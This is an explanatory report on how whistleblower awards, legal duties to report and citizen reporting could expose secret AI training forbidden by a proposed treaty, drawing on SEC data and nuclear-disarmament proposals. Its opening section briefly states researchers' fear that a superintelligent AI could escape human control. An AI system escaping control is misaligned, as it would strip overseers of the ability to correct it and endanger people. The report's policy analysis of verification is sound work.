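# Whistleblower rewards and informant networks for detecting illicit AI projects

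## Secret AI training and the people who would know about it

Whistleblowers are people who learn of a violation through their work and choose to report it to a body that can act on it. US agencies already pay them for reports of securities fraud and tax evasion. AI governance researchers have proposed that whistleblowers could also expose secret AI projects if states agreed to halt or limit the most advanced AI development. An illicit AI project here means AI training or research that an agreement or law forbids and that its operators conceal.

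The proposal responds to a fear about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every mental task. Some researchers expect that such a system, if built too early, could escape human control and even cause human extinction. They want states to postpone it until someone knows how to build it safely. But a state has little reason to hold back if it suspects its rivals of continuing in secret, so an agreement would need a national or international body to receive reports and check compliance.

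No such agreement exists. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but this does not restrict AI development. Even that understanding is not in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI), and at the same summit Trump declared that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted. The two sides have also discussed an emergency channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply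 chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Some companies have slowed down voluntarily. On 30 November the AI developer Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers voluntary steps insufficient and wants a US federal law, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such a law would not bind other countries.

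### What an agreement would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty article by article. Scher and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that argues for a halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states under the treaty. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses and concede that the political will for the plan is missing.

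Their first prohibition limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Scher and colleagues would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from on-site inspectors, and smaller runs would face no requirements. For models that existed before the agreement, further training would be capped at 10²³ FLOP. Developers were already exceeding these limits when the draft appeared. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by the middle of 2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴.

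A second set of rules covers the hardware. The draft measures chips against the H100, a processor that the US company Nvidia makes for AI data centres, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each state would submit a register of its clusters, listing their location, the type and number of chips and, where available, the serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days.

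The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. At 8-bit precision an H100 works about twice as fast, so sixteen of them, running at half their peak rate, complete roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Someone with a legal, unregistered set of chips could thus reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴.

Finally, the draft restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted. The authors call this restriction regrettable but argue that a limit on hardware alone would become less effective as algorithms improve. Each year, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was the year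 before. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which those same sixteen chips could do in a week.

### What instruments can miss

States can watch one another with their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. Their ability to detect a hidden AI project this way depends mostly on its size. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100-class chips is hard to hide because of its footprint and power consumption, and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and below 100 they expect detection to be quite difficult. Their own registration threshold is well below 100 chips, so for clusters of that size they rely on reporting laws, sales records, police work and people who talk.

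In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared imaging a promising way to detect the heat of a concealed data centre, but they warn that operators could disguise the centre as another kind of facility. They regard no single method as foolproof.

Banned research may be even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations came from work that used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher considers a cluster that small effectively undetectable, because he knows of no method that could reliably find every one in the world. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a researcher who wants to know which ones work at scale needs more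 chips and becomes easier to notice.

How much an insider could add also depends on who is cheating. Scher considers three kinds of violator: a state with expert security and perhaps secret data centres, an established and mostly law-abiding AI company, and an academic or small group that carries on out of conviction. Inspectors already know where the company is and can ask to come in. They may not know that a secret state project exists, so a report from inside would be most useful there.

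### Who would know

An insider is anyone with direct knowledge of a project through their work, including suppliers, builders and officials as well as researchers. Local residents are not insiders in this sense, though Wasil and colleagues would welcome reports from them too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the fullest attempt to match jobs to violations in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, and elsewhere. They assume that the owners of large clusters declare what they have used their chips for. An owner could then cheat by lying in the declaration, by running undeclared work on chips the verifying body knows about, or by keeping chips it does not know about.

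| Violation | People who would have information about it, after Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|
| False declaration of AI development or deployment | Researchers and engineers on the declared work; officials and executives who order or coordinate the deception; technical staff who defeat the monitoring devices |
| Undeclared use of a known cluster | Researchers and engineers on the hidden work, or on permitted work altered to cover for it; officials and executives; technical staff who defeat the monitoring devices; staff who manage or oversee the cluster |
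| Undeclared cluster | Researchers and engineers; officials and executives; staff who get round other checks; designers and installers of the cluster; construction, maintenance and security workers; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; finance, procurement and legal staff |

The more physical infrastructure a violation requires, the more people are likely to know something about it. A false declaration can stay among people who write code and their managers, many of whom have a stake in the project. A hidden cluster needs electricians, guards and someone to pay the invoices, who may feel no loyalty to the research but also understand less of it. An electrician can tell that a hall draws a great deal of power without knowing what the machines compute. A careful operator will add to this ignorance through compartmentalisation, dividing secret work so that each participant knows only a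 part.

Baker and colleagues point out that a person who suspects nothing may still know a fact that contradicts a declaration, so inspectors could show employees the entries about their own work and ask whether those entries are correct. A guard, for example, could confirm how many halls he patrols without knowing what a training run is. Baker and colleagues do not claim to know whether this would work against an operator who has picked loyal staff and kept them well apart.

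The table is inferred from what each violation requires, since there has not yet been an AI treaty to break. It is meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it applies less widely than it first seems to. A cluster just over the MIRI threshold needs no construction crew and perhaps only one buyer. Banned research on eight chips might have no witnesses except the people doing it. Scher also expects AI systems to take over a large share of AI research, which may leave fewer people who could report a violation.

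### One technician, four acts

Suppose a technician repairs machines in a data centre after an agreement like MIRI's has come into force. In one room she finds three servers with eight H100s each, a total of 24 chips, which is enough to require registration. Inspectors have shown her the register's entries for her building, and these serial numbers are not among them.

A person who chooses to report a violation to the verifying body is a whistleblower. The body can follow up on the report, for instance with a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, requested on the basis of specific information.

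An informant is a person whom an authority recruits or pays, often over a long time, to report on others. For example, an authority might pay someone monthly for notes on what arrives at a building and who stays late. The authority chooses the questions, and the informant may work for it for years without ever coming across an unregistered chip.

The technician might instead write that her supervisor is running an illegal project. That is a denunciation, an accusation against a particular person made to an authority, whatever its truth or motive. She may be right that he installed the servers, or she may want his job. In practice, denunciation is hard to separate from whistleblowing, because it is hard to report three servers in a locked room without implicating whoever has the key.

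A technician might instead photograph the racks for a foreign intelligence service and copy whatever else it asks for, perhaps including the AI model itself. Her own state will treat this as espionage even if the servers were illegal. Baker and colleagues think that governments may accept a formal whistleblower programme as legitimate, though they would never accept spying, and may even let employees speak to inspectors in private. The two sides would first have to agree on what a whistleblower may disclose. She could describe the violation, but she could not hand over models, data or code unless a technical safeguard kept their contents confidential. A government caught cheating would still have a strong incentive to call her a spy.

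Protection and payment do different things for a whistleblower, though people who favour such programmes often mention them together. Protection is meant to leave her no worse off than if she had kept quiet. She keeps her job, her name stays secret, no prosecutor pursues her and, if necessary, another country gives her family asylum. Payment leaves her better off, usually through a cash award if her information leads to a confirmed violation or a penalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission combines the two, as does the reporting article of the MIRI draft, but a state could forbid retaliation without paying anyone, or pay well and fail to keep her name secret. Payment may also weaken the moral motive that would have led her to report anyway, an effect economists call crowding out, whereas a promise not to dismiss her has no obvious way of doing that.

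People disagree about which of these arrangements a state should build. Supporters of rewards argue that insiders with well-paid careers and much to fear will seldom speak unless the award makes up for what they could lose. Others would make reporting a legal duty, an idea from the debate on nuclear disarmament. The duty would be part of societal verification, in which citizens and professionals help check compliance with a treaty alongside instruments and inspectors. Most designers of AI treaties want protected insiders as one layer among several, to catch some of what chip monitoring and inspections miss. Opponents of rewards reply that a society that pays people to report on their colleagues loses trust and privacy at work, and gets false accusations as well as true ones.

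## The case for paying insiders to report

Supporters of awards argue that too few insiders will report out of conscience alone. In *Why Whistleblowing Works*, Kohn (2024) links this argument to Gary Becker's economic theory of crime, which holds that people break the law when the expected gain exceeds the expected punishment. A government can therefore deter crime by making punishment harsher or more likely. Awards make punishment more likely because they give people who know about a violation a reason to report it. Kohn represents whistleblowers professionally and so has an interest in awards, but economists without that interest have studied the same idea.

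*Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017) reports that US enforcement of tax and securities law had shifted dramatically over the previous decade from auditors and agents towards paid whistleblowers. The best-known programme is run by the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Scher considers it a direct model for exposing secret AI projects, and *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) suggests similar reward percentages for AI.

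### How the SEC programme works

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Suppose an accountant discovers that her employer, a listed company, has been recording sales that never took place. To qualify for an award, she must report voluntarily, which means before the SEC or certain other authorities ask her about the matter. Her information must also be original, meaning it comes from her own knowledge or analysis. She can file anonymously if a lawyer submits the report for her, but she must identify herself to the SEC before it pays her. Section 922 of the act forbids her employer to retaliate against her.

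After that she can do little but wait and help. She can claim between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects, which may be less than the amount ordered, but only if SEC staff use her information in a successful case that brings sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions to investigators, identified witnesses and helped them prepare subpoenas. The SEC granted an award but paid nothing, because it had not yet collected anything from the violator.

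Within the 10–30% range, the SEC gives most weight to how significant the information was, and also considers how much the whistleblower helped. It may pay more for information about violations that are partly abroad, where its staff would struggle to gather evidence themselves. In smaller cases, it starts from the full 30% if the whistleblower has done nothing that counts against her. These are cases where a 30% award would be at most $5 million, which means the SEC collects up to about $16.7 million.

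The SEC can also reduce an award. In fiscal 2025 it cut eight because the whistleblower had waited too long and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Both rules would matter for AI. Nearly every researcher in a secret project has taken part in the violation, so a programme that excluded all participants would turn away the people who know most. Delay is a problem because fines, and therefore awards, usually grow with the violation. An insider motivated only by money might wait to report a forbidden training run until it had finished and produced a dangerous model.

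The SEC pays whistleblower awards from a special fund that it fills with money from violators, not taxpayers. The fund held about $319 million at the end of September 2025. Whistleblowers can live outside the United States. The SEC received tips from all over the world in fiscal 2025, and China was among the five foreign countries that produced the most.

### What it has paid

By 30 September 2024, the end of its fiscal year, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, according to the National Law Review. Awards over the next two fiscal years bring the total to more than $2.4 billion. The National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* shows that the annual figures vary a great deal.

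| Fiscal year | Whistleblower awards | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | about $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | about $158 million | 348 |

The awards went to 48 people in 2025 and 65 in 2026. The 2026 average was about $2.4 million per person, but most recipients probably received less, since Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026) mentions a single award of more than $50 million in April, nearly a third of the year's total.

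Enforcement actions fell by 56% in three years. Awards lag behind cases, so the two columns do not move together from year to year, but without successful cases awards would eventually stop. An accountant's chance of an award for reporting fraud today therefore depends on how keen the SEC will be to pursue it, perhaps under another chairman.

An older US law, the False Claims Act, depends less on an agency's willingness to pursue a case. It lets a private person bring a "qui tam" suit, which means suing on the government's behalf over fraud against it, such as a contractor's bill for work he never did, and keeping part of the proceeds. The National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of Rewards* puts the whistleblower's share at 15–30% of what the government collects, so the minimum is higher than the SEC's. If the Justice Department declines to take over the case, the whistleblower can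 continue alone, whereas an SEC whistleblower cannot bring a case on the SEC's behalf. But the lawsuit usually ends up public, with her name on it. The SEC's method suits a secret AI project better, since an insider could hardly sue her own government in open court over a laboratory it denies having.

### The insider's choice

The argument for awards can be written as an inequality. An insider who weighs the consequences will report if

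qR + m > L

where q is the chance that she receives an award and R is its size. The term m is the moral value of reporting, expressed as the amount of money that would matter as much to her. L is her expected loss, so a 50% chance of losing $5 million in future earnings counts as $2.5 million.

In a hypothetical case, a company would pay a $50 million fine and the whistleblower would get 20% of it, or $10 million. Her expected loss from reporting is $2.5 million. If she has no moral motive, her chance of receiving the award, q, must be at least 25% for her to break even. If doing the right thing is worth $1 million to her, the award only has to make up the other $1.5 million, so a q of 15% is enough.

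By raising the award from 20% to 30% of the fine, an agency could lower the break-even chance from 25% to about 17% for the insider with no moral motive. Halving her expected loss instead, perhaps by keeping her name secret, would lower it to 12.5%. In this case protection has a larger effect than the bigger award, and it also helps people who would have reported for nothing. The calculation assumes that m stays the same when money is offered, which opponents of awards dispute.

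Since the inequality multiplies q by R, doubling her chance of payment has the same effect as doubling the award, but only if she is indifferent to risk. Few people are when their career is at stake. Suppose the insider's savings and future earnings come to $3 million and reporting would certainly cost her $2.5 million. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount to her satisfaction. On that assumption, and leaving m out, she would need a 59% chance of the $10 million award to report. Doubling the award to $20 million would only lower this to 48%. If she thinks her chance is 30%, doubling it to 60% would be just enough to persuade her, while doubling the award would not.

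That chance is lower than it may seem because the agency must act on her report, win a large enough penalty, collect the money and accept that her information led to the result. If each step has a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, q is 24%, which is slightly too low for even the risk-neutral insider in the example to report.

She will probably judge her prospects by what has happened to others. In fiscal 2025 the SEC refused awards to 275 people, almost six times as many as it paid. Some of those claims are frivolous, and people can claim even when the staff never used their information, so the ratio doesn't measure a well-informed accountant's chances, but she may still find it discouraging. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the agency had refused all 24 claims it decided in those three months. The large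 awards came later in the year. A new body for AI would have no record, so it might do well to pay a few early awards quickly, even small ones.

### How large an award should be

Even if an insider stays quiet because of what she would lose by reporting, a greater loss does not always call for a larger reward. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) shows this in a model where whistleblowers bear a personal cost and a reward may encourage false reports. The best reward is nonmonotonic in the personal cost, meaning that it rises over some ranges of cost and falls over others.

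The best award can rise with the insider's loss up to a point and then drop to zero, as an invented example much simpler than a full model shows. Suppose a true report prevents $20 million of harm, and every $1 million added to the award causes $2 million of harm through false accusations and wasted investigations. The insider reports only if the award at least matches what she would lose by reporting. If she would lose $3 million, the government should offer $3 million, accepting $6 million of harm to prevent $20 million. If she would lose $9 million, it should offer $9 million, though the net benefit is only $2 million. If she would lose more than $10 million, an award large enough to persuade her would cause more harm than her report prevents, so the government should offer nothing.

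Givati's *Of Snitches and Riches* (2018), the full article behind his earlier post, also finds that the best reward can rise or fall as the risk of a false report grows. A greater likelihood of successful false reports may call for a larger reward. A plausible reason is that false reports weaken deterrence. If the innocent are often punished too, obeying the law offers less safety, and the government needs more true reports to restore the gap between the guilty's and the innocent's chances of punishment. At some point, false reports become so harmful that paying for more reports makes matters worse.

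*A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* also compares rewards with relying on police officers and investigators, and concludes that rewards are the better choice when the risk of a false report is small. Some AI violations might meet that condition. If a data-centre technician reports three unregistered servers, an inspector can visit and read the serial numbers. It would be much harder to check a claim that two colleagues have been discussing a forbidden training method.

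In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Spagnolo, Buccirossi and Immordino consider a government that can punish false reports as well as pay for true ones. They conclude that when retaliation is severe, rewards should be larger and penalties for fraudulent reports tougher. An insider in a secret state project might face prison, so their argument implies offering her a large reward. But they add that reward programmes are not viable where whistleblower protection is imperfect and courts are imprecise. A verifying body would have to overcome both weaknesses in countries where it has no police or courts of its own.

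The violator's gain also matters, because the violator can use part of it to pay insiders to stay silent. Someone who expects to make $1 billion from a violation can offer an insider far more than someone who expects to make $1 million, so the award has to be larger to compete. An award set as a percentage of the fine keeps up only if the fine increases with the gain.

An award can also be too large. If it exceeded the penalty, two people could agree to commit a violation, have one report the other, use the award to pay the fine and split the rest. With a $10 million fine and a $12 million award, they would make $2 million. The SEC's percentages rule this out, because the pair would lose at least 70 cents of every dollar they paid. A treaty body that paid fixed sums would have to keep them below the penalty or refuse to pay anyone who had helped plan the violation.

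### Applying the argument to AI

If superintelligence could be controlled, whoever built it first might gain an enormous commercial or military advantage, and an ordinary fine would hardly deter anyone from trying. Suppose a company expects to gain $1 billion from an illicit project, but would lose that gain and pay a $50 million fine if the project were exposed in time. The company has a financial reason to go ahead unless the chance of exposure is above 95%. If the fine were also $1 billion, a 50% chance would be enough to deter it. Large gains therefore call for both heavier penalties and better detection, and heavier penalties would also increase any award paid as a share of them. Beri and Baker make a similar argument about states, which might be less willing to break an AI agreement if an international whistleblower programme made discovery more likely.

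The people involved may also have a lot to lose. Consider a researcher who earns $1 million a year and expects that reporting will keep her out of work for five years. With a 25% chance of payment and no moral motive, she would need an award of $20 million. If awards are 20% of the fine, the fine would have to be $100 million. The average SEC award in 2026 would replace less than two and a half years of her salary. A security guard who earns $50,000 a year and expects to lose two years' pay would need only $400,000 on the same terms. He would report for $20 million even if his chance of payment were 0.5%. Fairly small awards can therefore persuade support staff to report, but the researcher is the one who can explain what the machines are doing.

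The small size of the field should help. Scher thinks that the researchers relevant to frontier AI probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. A verifying body could write to every one of them to explain what it pays, how to report and what protection it offers, which it could not do for everyone who might witness securities fraud. But in a small field, a whistleblower may find it hard to get another job, even if it is only rumoured that she reported. Scher also expects that a criminal ban would reduce total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a figure he describes as speculative. The people who carried on would presumably be those who thought the ban mistaken or did not care about it. Their m would be close to zero, or even negative if they regarded reporting as a betrayal, so the award would have to supply more of the motive to report.

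Supporters also argue that rewards can deter illicit projects even if nobody collects one, because every person the organiser hires could profit by exposing him. If each of 50 participants independently has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one will do so is 39%. If awards raised each person's chance to 2%, it would be 64%. Real participants' decisions are not independent, since an organiser will choose people who trust one another, but he cannot know what they will think of the project in two years.

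The organiser could try to pay insiders for their silence. In the earlier example, with a 50% chance of a $10 million award and a loss of $2.5 million, reporting is worth $2.5 million to each insider with no moral motive. Matching that for 20 people would cost him $50 million, as much as the fine. An organiser with $1 billion at stake could afford it. But no court would enforce the bargain, and any of the 20 could take his money and then report him anonymously.

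An organiser of an illicit project who fears being reported would be safer hiring fewer people and telling each of them less. The supporters' case seems strongest here, because a large project run this way will be slower and more expensive even if nobody ever reports it. The total paid to whistleblowers would then understate the programme's value, since it would exclude projects that organisers abandoned or never managed to staff.

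## The case for a legal duty to report, as proposed for nuclear disarmament

An award leaves an insider free to stay silent. In the late 1950s, several supporters of nuclear disarmament proposed that every citizen have a legal duty to report forbidden weapons to an international authority, even if the citizen's own government was making them. Some also proposed paying people who reported.

### Inspection by the people

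Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bomb, suggested in 1946 that civil society could help monitor nuclear agreements, according to Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian's *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023). A decade later, Lewis Bohn, who wrote a memorandum for RAND, and Seymour Melman, an engineer at Columbia University, independently produced detailed plans. The abstract of RAND's *Psychological inspection* describes the principle as looking for violations "in people, not in places".

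Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, started from the weaknesses of physical inspection. A government could hide a factory or switch to a technology that inspectors were not watching, but it would still need workers. He estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger land areas, and that an intercontinental missile cost about $2 million to build. At $5 an hour, each missile took 400,000 hours of labour, including the labour that went into parts and materials. The whole force would therefore require the equivalent of 40,000 to 80,000 people working for a year, and a single defector could reveal the project.

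Melman wanted disarmament agreements to require citizens to report violations, and he proposed ways to get their reports past a hostile government. Inspectors would receive radio and television time to explain the agreement and describe signs of a violation, such as parts machined to the unusual precision that missile gyroscopes need. Citizens would write to a public address in the capital. The inspectorate would constantly post test letters to itself from all over the country to detect whether the government was opening or withholding mail. Anyone who reported would automatically have the inspectorate's protection, perhaps including help in moving abroad. A verifying body for AI could similarly test a reporting website by sending it dummy reports from inside each country.

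### Duty and reward together

The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wrote a duty to report into a draft revision of the United Nations Charter. Under their clause, quoted in Rotblat's *Societal Verification* (1993), anyone with information about a violation "shall immediately report" it to a UN inspection service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding people who reported and for granting them and their families asylum. No nation could penalise them, directly or indirectly.

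Bohn also approved of rewards, but he wanted every participating government to pass a law against violating the agreement and against keeping a violation secret from the international agency. Each government would also have to publicise that law, and failing to do so would count as a major violation.

In his 1961 book *The Voice of the Dolphins*, Szilard suggested a tax-free award of $1 million, which would be more than $10 million in today's money, or over four times the average SEC award in 2026. The accused government would pay, and the whistleblower would have to return the money if her information turned out to be invalid. She would apparently receive it while the authority was still checking her report, whereas an SEC whistleblower has to wait until the agency has collected a fine. Earlier payment makes the offer more attractive to someone who may have to leave her job the same day.

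A liar would have to return the money, so he would gain little unless he could spend it or disappear first. But *Arms Control Procedure* (Portnoy, 1971) recounts that Szilard also proposed offices where a person could walk in with his family, give evidence and receive asylum. Money is hard to recover from someone who has resettled abroad. The authority could hold the award in an account until it had checked the report, but then an honest whistleblower would have to wait too. The accused government might also refuse to pay. Portnoy found it hard to imagine how anyone could deliver a reward, or protect an informer's right to travel, if a hostile government tried to prevent it.

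A legal duty changes the inequality from the case for awards. If the government honours the law, the insider's expected loss L is smaller because nobody can prosecute her for reporting. Her moral motive m may be larger, since some people do what the law requires simply because the law requires it. Under Bohn's version, staying silent also has a cost. If s is her chance of being convicted for silence and F is the cost of the punishment to her, she will report if

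qR + m + sF > L

The threat of punishment for silence would probably add little to an insider's incentive to report. If the punishment would cost her $1 million and she sees a 2% chance of conviction, it adds $20,000, which is negligible beside the $2.5 million loss in the earlier example. To convict her, a prosecutor would have to prove what she knew, and in a secret state project the prosecutor would work for the government that ordered the violation. Punishing silence could even discourage reports, because an insider who hesitated for a month would already have broken the law and would expose her own crime by reporting. A duty like Bohn's would therefore need an amnesty for people who report late.

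Portnoy expected little from such a law. He thought people would do nothing if their government gave them contradictory instructions, especially if circumstances had changed and breaking the treaty seemed justified.

Rotblat supported the duty but disagreed with Clark, Sohn, Szilard and Bohn about rewards. He accepted that a payment might sometimes be a useful inducement, and he did not object to covering a person's expenses. But he thought people should report out of a deeply felt moral obligation, and he feared that rewards would be counterproductive and encourage false reports. He gave no evidence for this fear. Szilard's refund would remove some of the temptation to lie, but it would not reassure honest people who might find an offer of money distasteful.

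### Rotblat's argument

Joseph Rotblat was a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb and later co-founded Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. He introduced the term "societal verification" in 1992, according to Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian. The Cold War had just ended, a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons seemed possible, and inspectors had recently discovered that Iraq had hidden nuclear work for years.

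Rotblat first argued that instruments could not verify nuclear disarmament reliably enough. He set a higher standard than Melman, who had considered foolproof inspection both unattainable and unnecessary, or Szilard, who in *On Disarmament* (1961) had blamed the apparent difficulty of inspection on people's habit of thinking in terms of a foolproof treaty. For other weapons, Rotblat wrote, verification that is 90–95% effective is generally acceptable. But once states had abolished nuclear weapons, a government that kept even a few could blackmail the rest, so the error would have to be very nearly zero. He expected instruments to improve, but not enough to meet that standard.

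Citizens would have to expose the violations that inspectors miss. If inspectors missed 5% of violations and citizens exposed 80% of those, only 1% of all violations would remain hidden. The 80% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that citizens are as likely to expose a government that fools inspectors as any other. They may be less likely to, because a government that is good at hiding buildings may also be good at choosing loyal staff.

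Rotblat thought citizens could detect a secret nuclear weapons programme because it would need complex facilities and many people with specialised skills. He wanted organisations of scientists to keep a register of these specialists and look out for changes of employer, a sudden lack of publications, or a project that hired more young engineers than its stated purpose justified. He believed they could do this without appearing to spy on their colleagues, though scientists on the register might disagree. The method also depends on open science. Rotblat expected the secret weapons laboratories to close or convert to other work, after which a physicist who stopped publishing would stand out. AI companies keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons, so a lack of publications from an AI researcher would be much weaker evidence of an illicit project.

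These two steps are in tension. Instruments are inadequate because even a few weapons matter, but hiding a few weapons may take only a few people. Portnoy had already warned that "a small cabal of scientists and politicians" might evade a total ban with three or four warheads that fitted into suitcases. Melman had asked three teams to plan ways of evading inspection. One team concluded that the best chance was to hide weapons while disarmament was still being introduced, and Melman agreed. Thousands of people would have built those weapons legally, and only the handful who hid them would know about the violation. An AI agreement with a low limit on chips faces the same difficulty.

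Rotblat argued that states could make reporting both a right and a civic duty. The treaty would require each state to pass a law establishing this, so a person who told the international authority about a secret bomb would be obeying her country's law instead of committing treason. He answered the objection that this infringes sovereignty by arguing that every treaty does. His example was Britain's acceptance that European Community law took precedence over its own, an arrangement it has since left. He also suggested putting a reporting clause into every new treaty to find out whether states would accept it.

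A government that is willing to break the treaty may also be willing to break the law that protects whistleblowers. Rotblat considered this problem in the case of Iraq under Saddam Hussein. If Iraq refused to join the treaty, other states would assume it wanted nuclear weapons and impose sanctions. If it joined, it would have to admit international monitoring offices, where Iraqis could report violations. Rotblat thought a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation and stop the violation. Melman had been less hopeful about the Soviet Union, where he thought inspectors would have to work almost entirely without the public's help unless conditions changed.

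The last step in Rotblat's argument is that loyalty to mankind can outrank loyalty to the state. He observed that people are loyal not only to their families but also to larger groups, such as a profession or a nation, because larger groups give them more security. Since nuclear weapons endangered the whole species, he thought it was time for people to extend their loyalty to mankind. Scientists were already close to this view because their work crosses borders.

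Rotblat named the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov among people whom states had punished for following their conscience, but he also named Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953 for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. The Rosenbergs' case concerned espionage for a rival state, and governments fear that a duty to report would give cover to such espionage. But if reporting is lawful, a person might do it out of ordinary respect for the law, without needing a more demanding loyalty to conscience. Rotblat's best evidence of public support suggests that many people saw it that way.

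### The poll of 1958

That evidence was a poll that the sociologist William Evan organised for Melman's study in March 1958. Interviewers questioned about 3,600 people in six countries. They first asked whether people favoured a worldwide organisation that would inspect regularly to make sure that no nation made atom bombs, hydrogen bombs or missiles. They then asked whether each person should have a duty to report secret attempts to make these weapons. Finally, they asked people whether they would report to the organisation's local office if they knew that someone in their own country was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons.

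| Country | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report personally | Yes to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 91% | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| United States | 70% | 73% | 80% | 56% |
| West Germany | 92% | 86% | 73% | 71% |
| France | 85% | 74% | 63% | 57% |
| India | 78% | 71% | 63% | 60% |
| Britain | 72% | 54% | 50% | 44% |

In the United States, support rose from each question to the next, although Evan had expected it to fall as the demands on the respondent grew. Americans who opposed inspection often said that the Russians could not be trusted, while those who would report often said that people should obey the law. Evan also questioned New York members of the American Legion, a patriotic veterans' organisation, and 59% of them said they would report. He concluded that people who said yes may have been thinking of peace or their duty as citizens, and not necessarily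 of a loyalty above the nation.

Rotblat regarded scientists and engineers as the key group for citizen reporting, and he pointed out that 84% of those in the poll would report a violation, compared with 69% of everyone else. But the poll included only 51 of them, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 94%. Nationality may also explain part of the gap. The 69% combines about 1,600 Americans, 80% of whom were willing to report, with 1,000 Britons, half of whom were, and much smaller samples from the other countries. If most of the 51 were American, their answers hardly differed from those of other Americans.

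Rotblat wrote that the samples matched each population by sex and age, but the Indian sample contained 189 men and 61 women. Since 69% of the men and 44% of the women were willing to report, equal numbers of each would have lowered India's overall figure from 63% to about 57%.

The poll shows that the idea did not repel people, even during the Cold War. A Norwegian survey in 1964 also found overwhelming support, according to Portnoy. But he noted that the personal question from 1958 asked about "someone" making weapons, and it is unclear how many people thought this might include their own government. The question also didn't mention that respondents might lose their jobs or go to prison for reporting. Evan thought that opinions on such a new and hypothetical matter might not predict behaviour well, although he expected public support to grow once the law required reporting.

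Melman argued that even if only half the people who said they would report actually did, they would still be a massive obstacle to secret weapons work. That would be true if secret programmes hired at random. But in all six countries, the people who worried most about nuclear war were also the most willing to report, so a government could lower its risk of being reported by hiring people who worried less. The organiser of an illicit AI project could do the same.

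### From citizens' duty to public data

Interest in the idea faded later in the 1960s. Bansak (2012) attributes this to the worsening Cold War and to reconnaissance satellites, which let governments check on one another without relying on individuals to report violations. In 1960, a scientist had asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would let his whole population report violations to an international agency. Khrushchev replied that he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time. Portnoy, who describes the exchange, thought that perhaps the only accurate way to find out what governments would accept was to make them the offer.

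Portnoy tried to revive the idea in 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union were developing missiles with several warheads that could each strike a different target. Satellite photographs cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, just as they cannot show what the chips in a data centre are computing. The technicians who fit the warheads do know. Portnoy suggested that the two governments ban these missiles, publish the agreement in both countries and invite people to report violations by post. Verification would still rely mainly on instruments that detect forbidden tests. The arms agreements of 1972 instead left such missiles unrestricted and relied on national technical means.

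Campaigners later put citizen reporting into the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a draft treaty for abolishing nuclear weapons. The draft would protect people who report violations and give them a right of asylum, according to Avery's *Protecting Whistleblowers* (2013). A UN working group discussed it in Geneva in 2013, but no state has adopted it.

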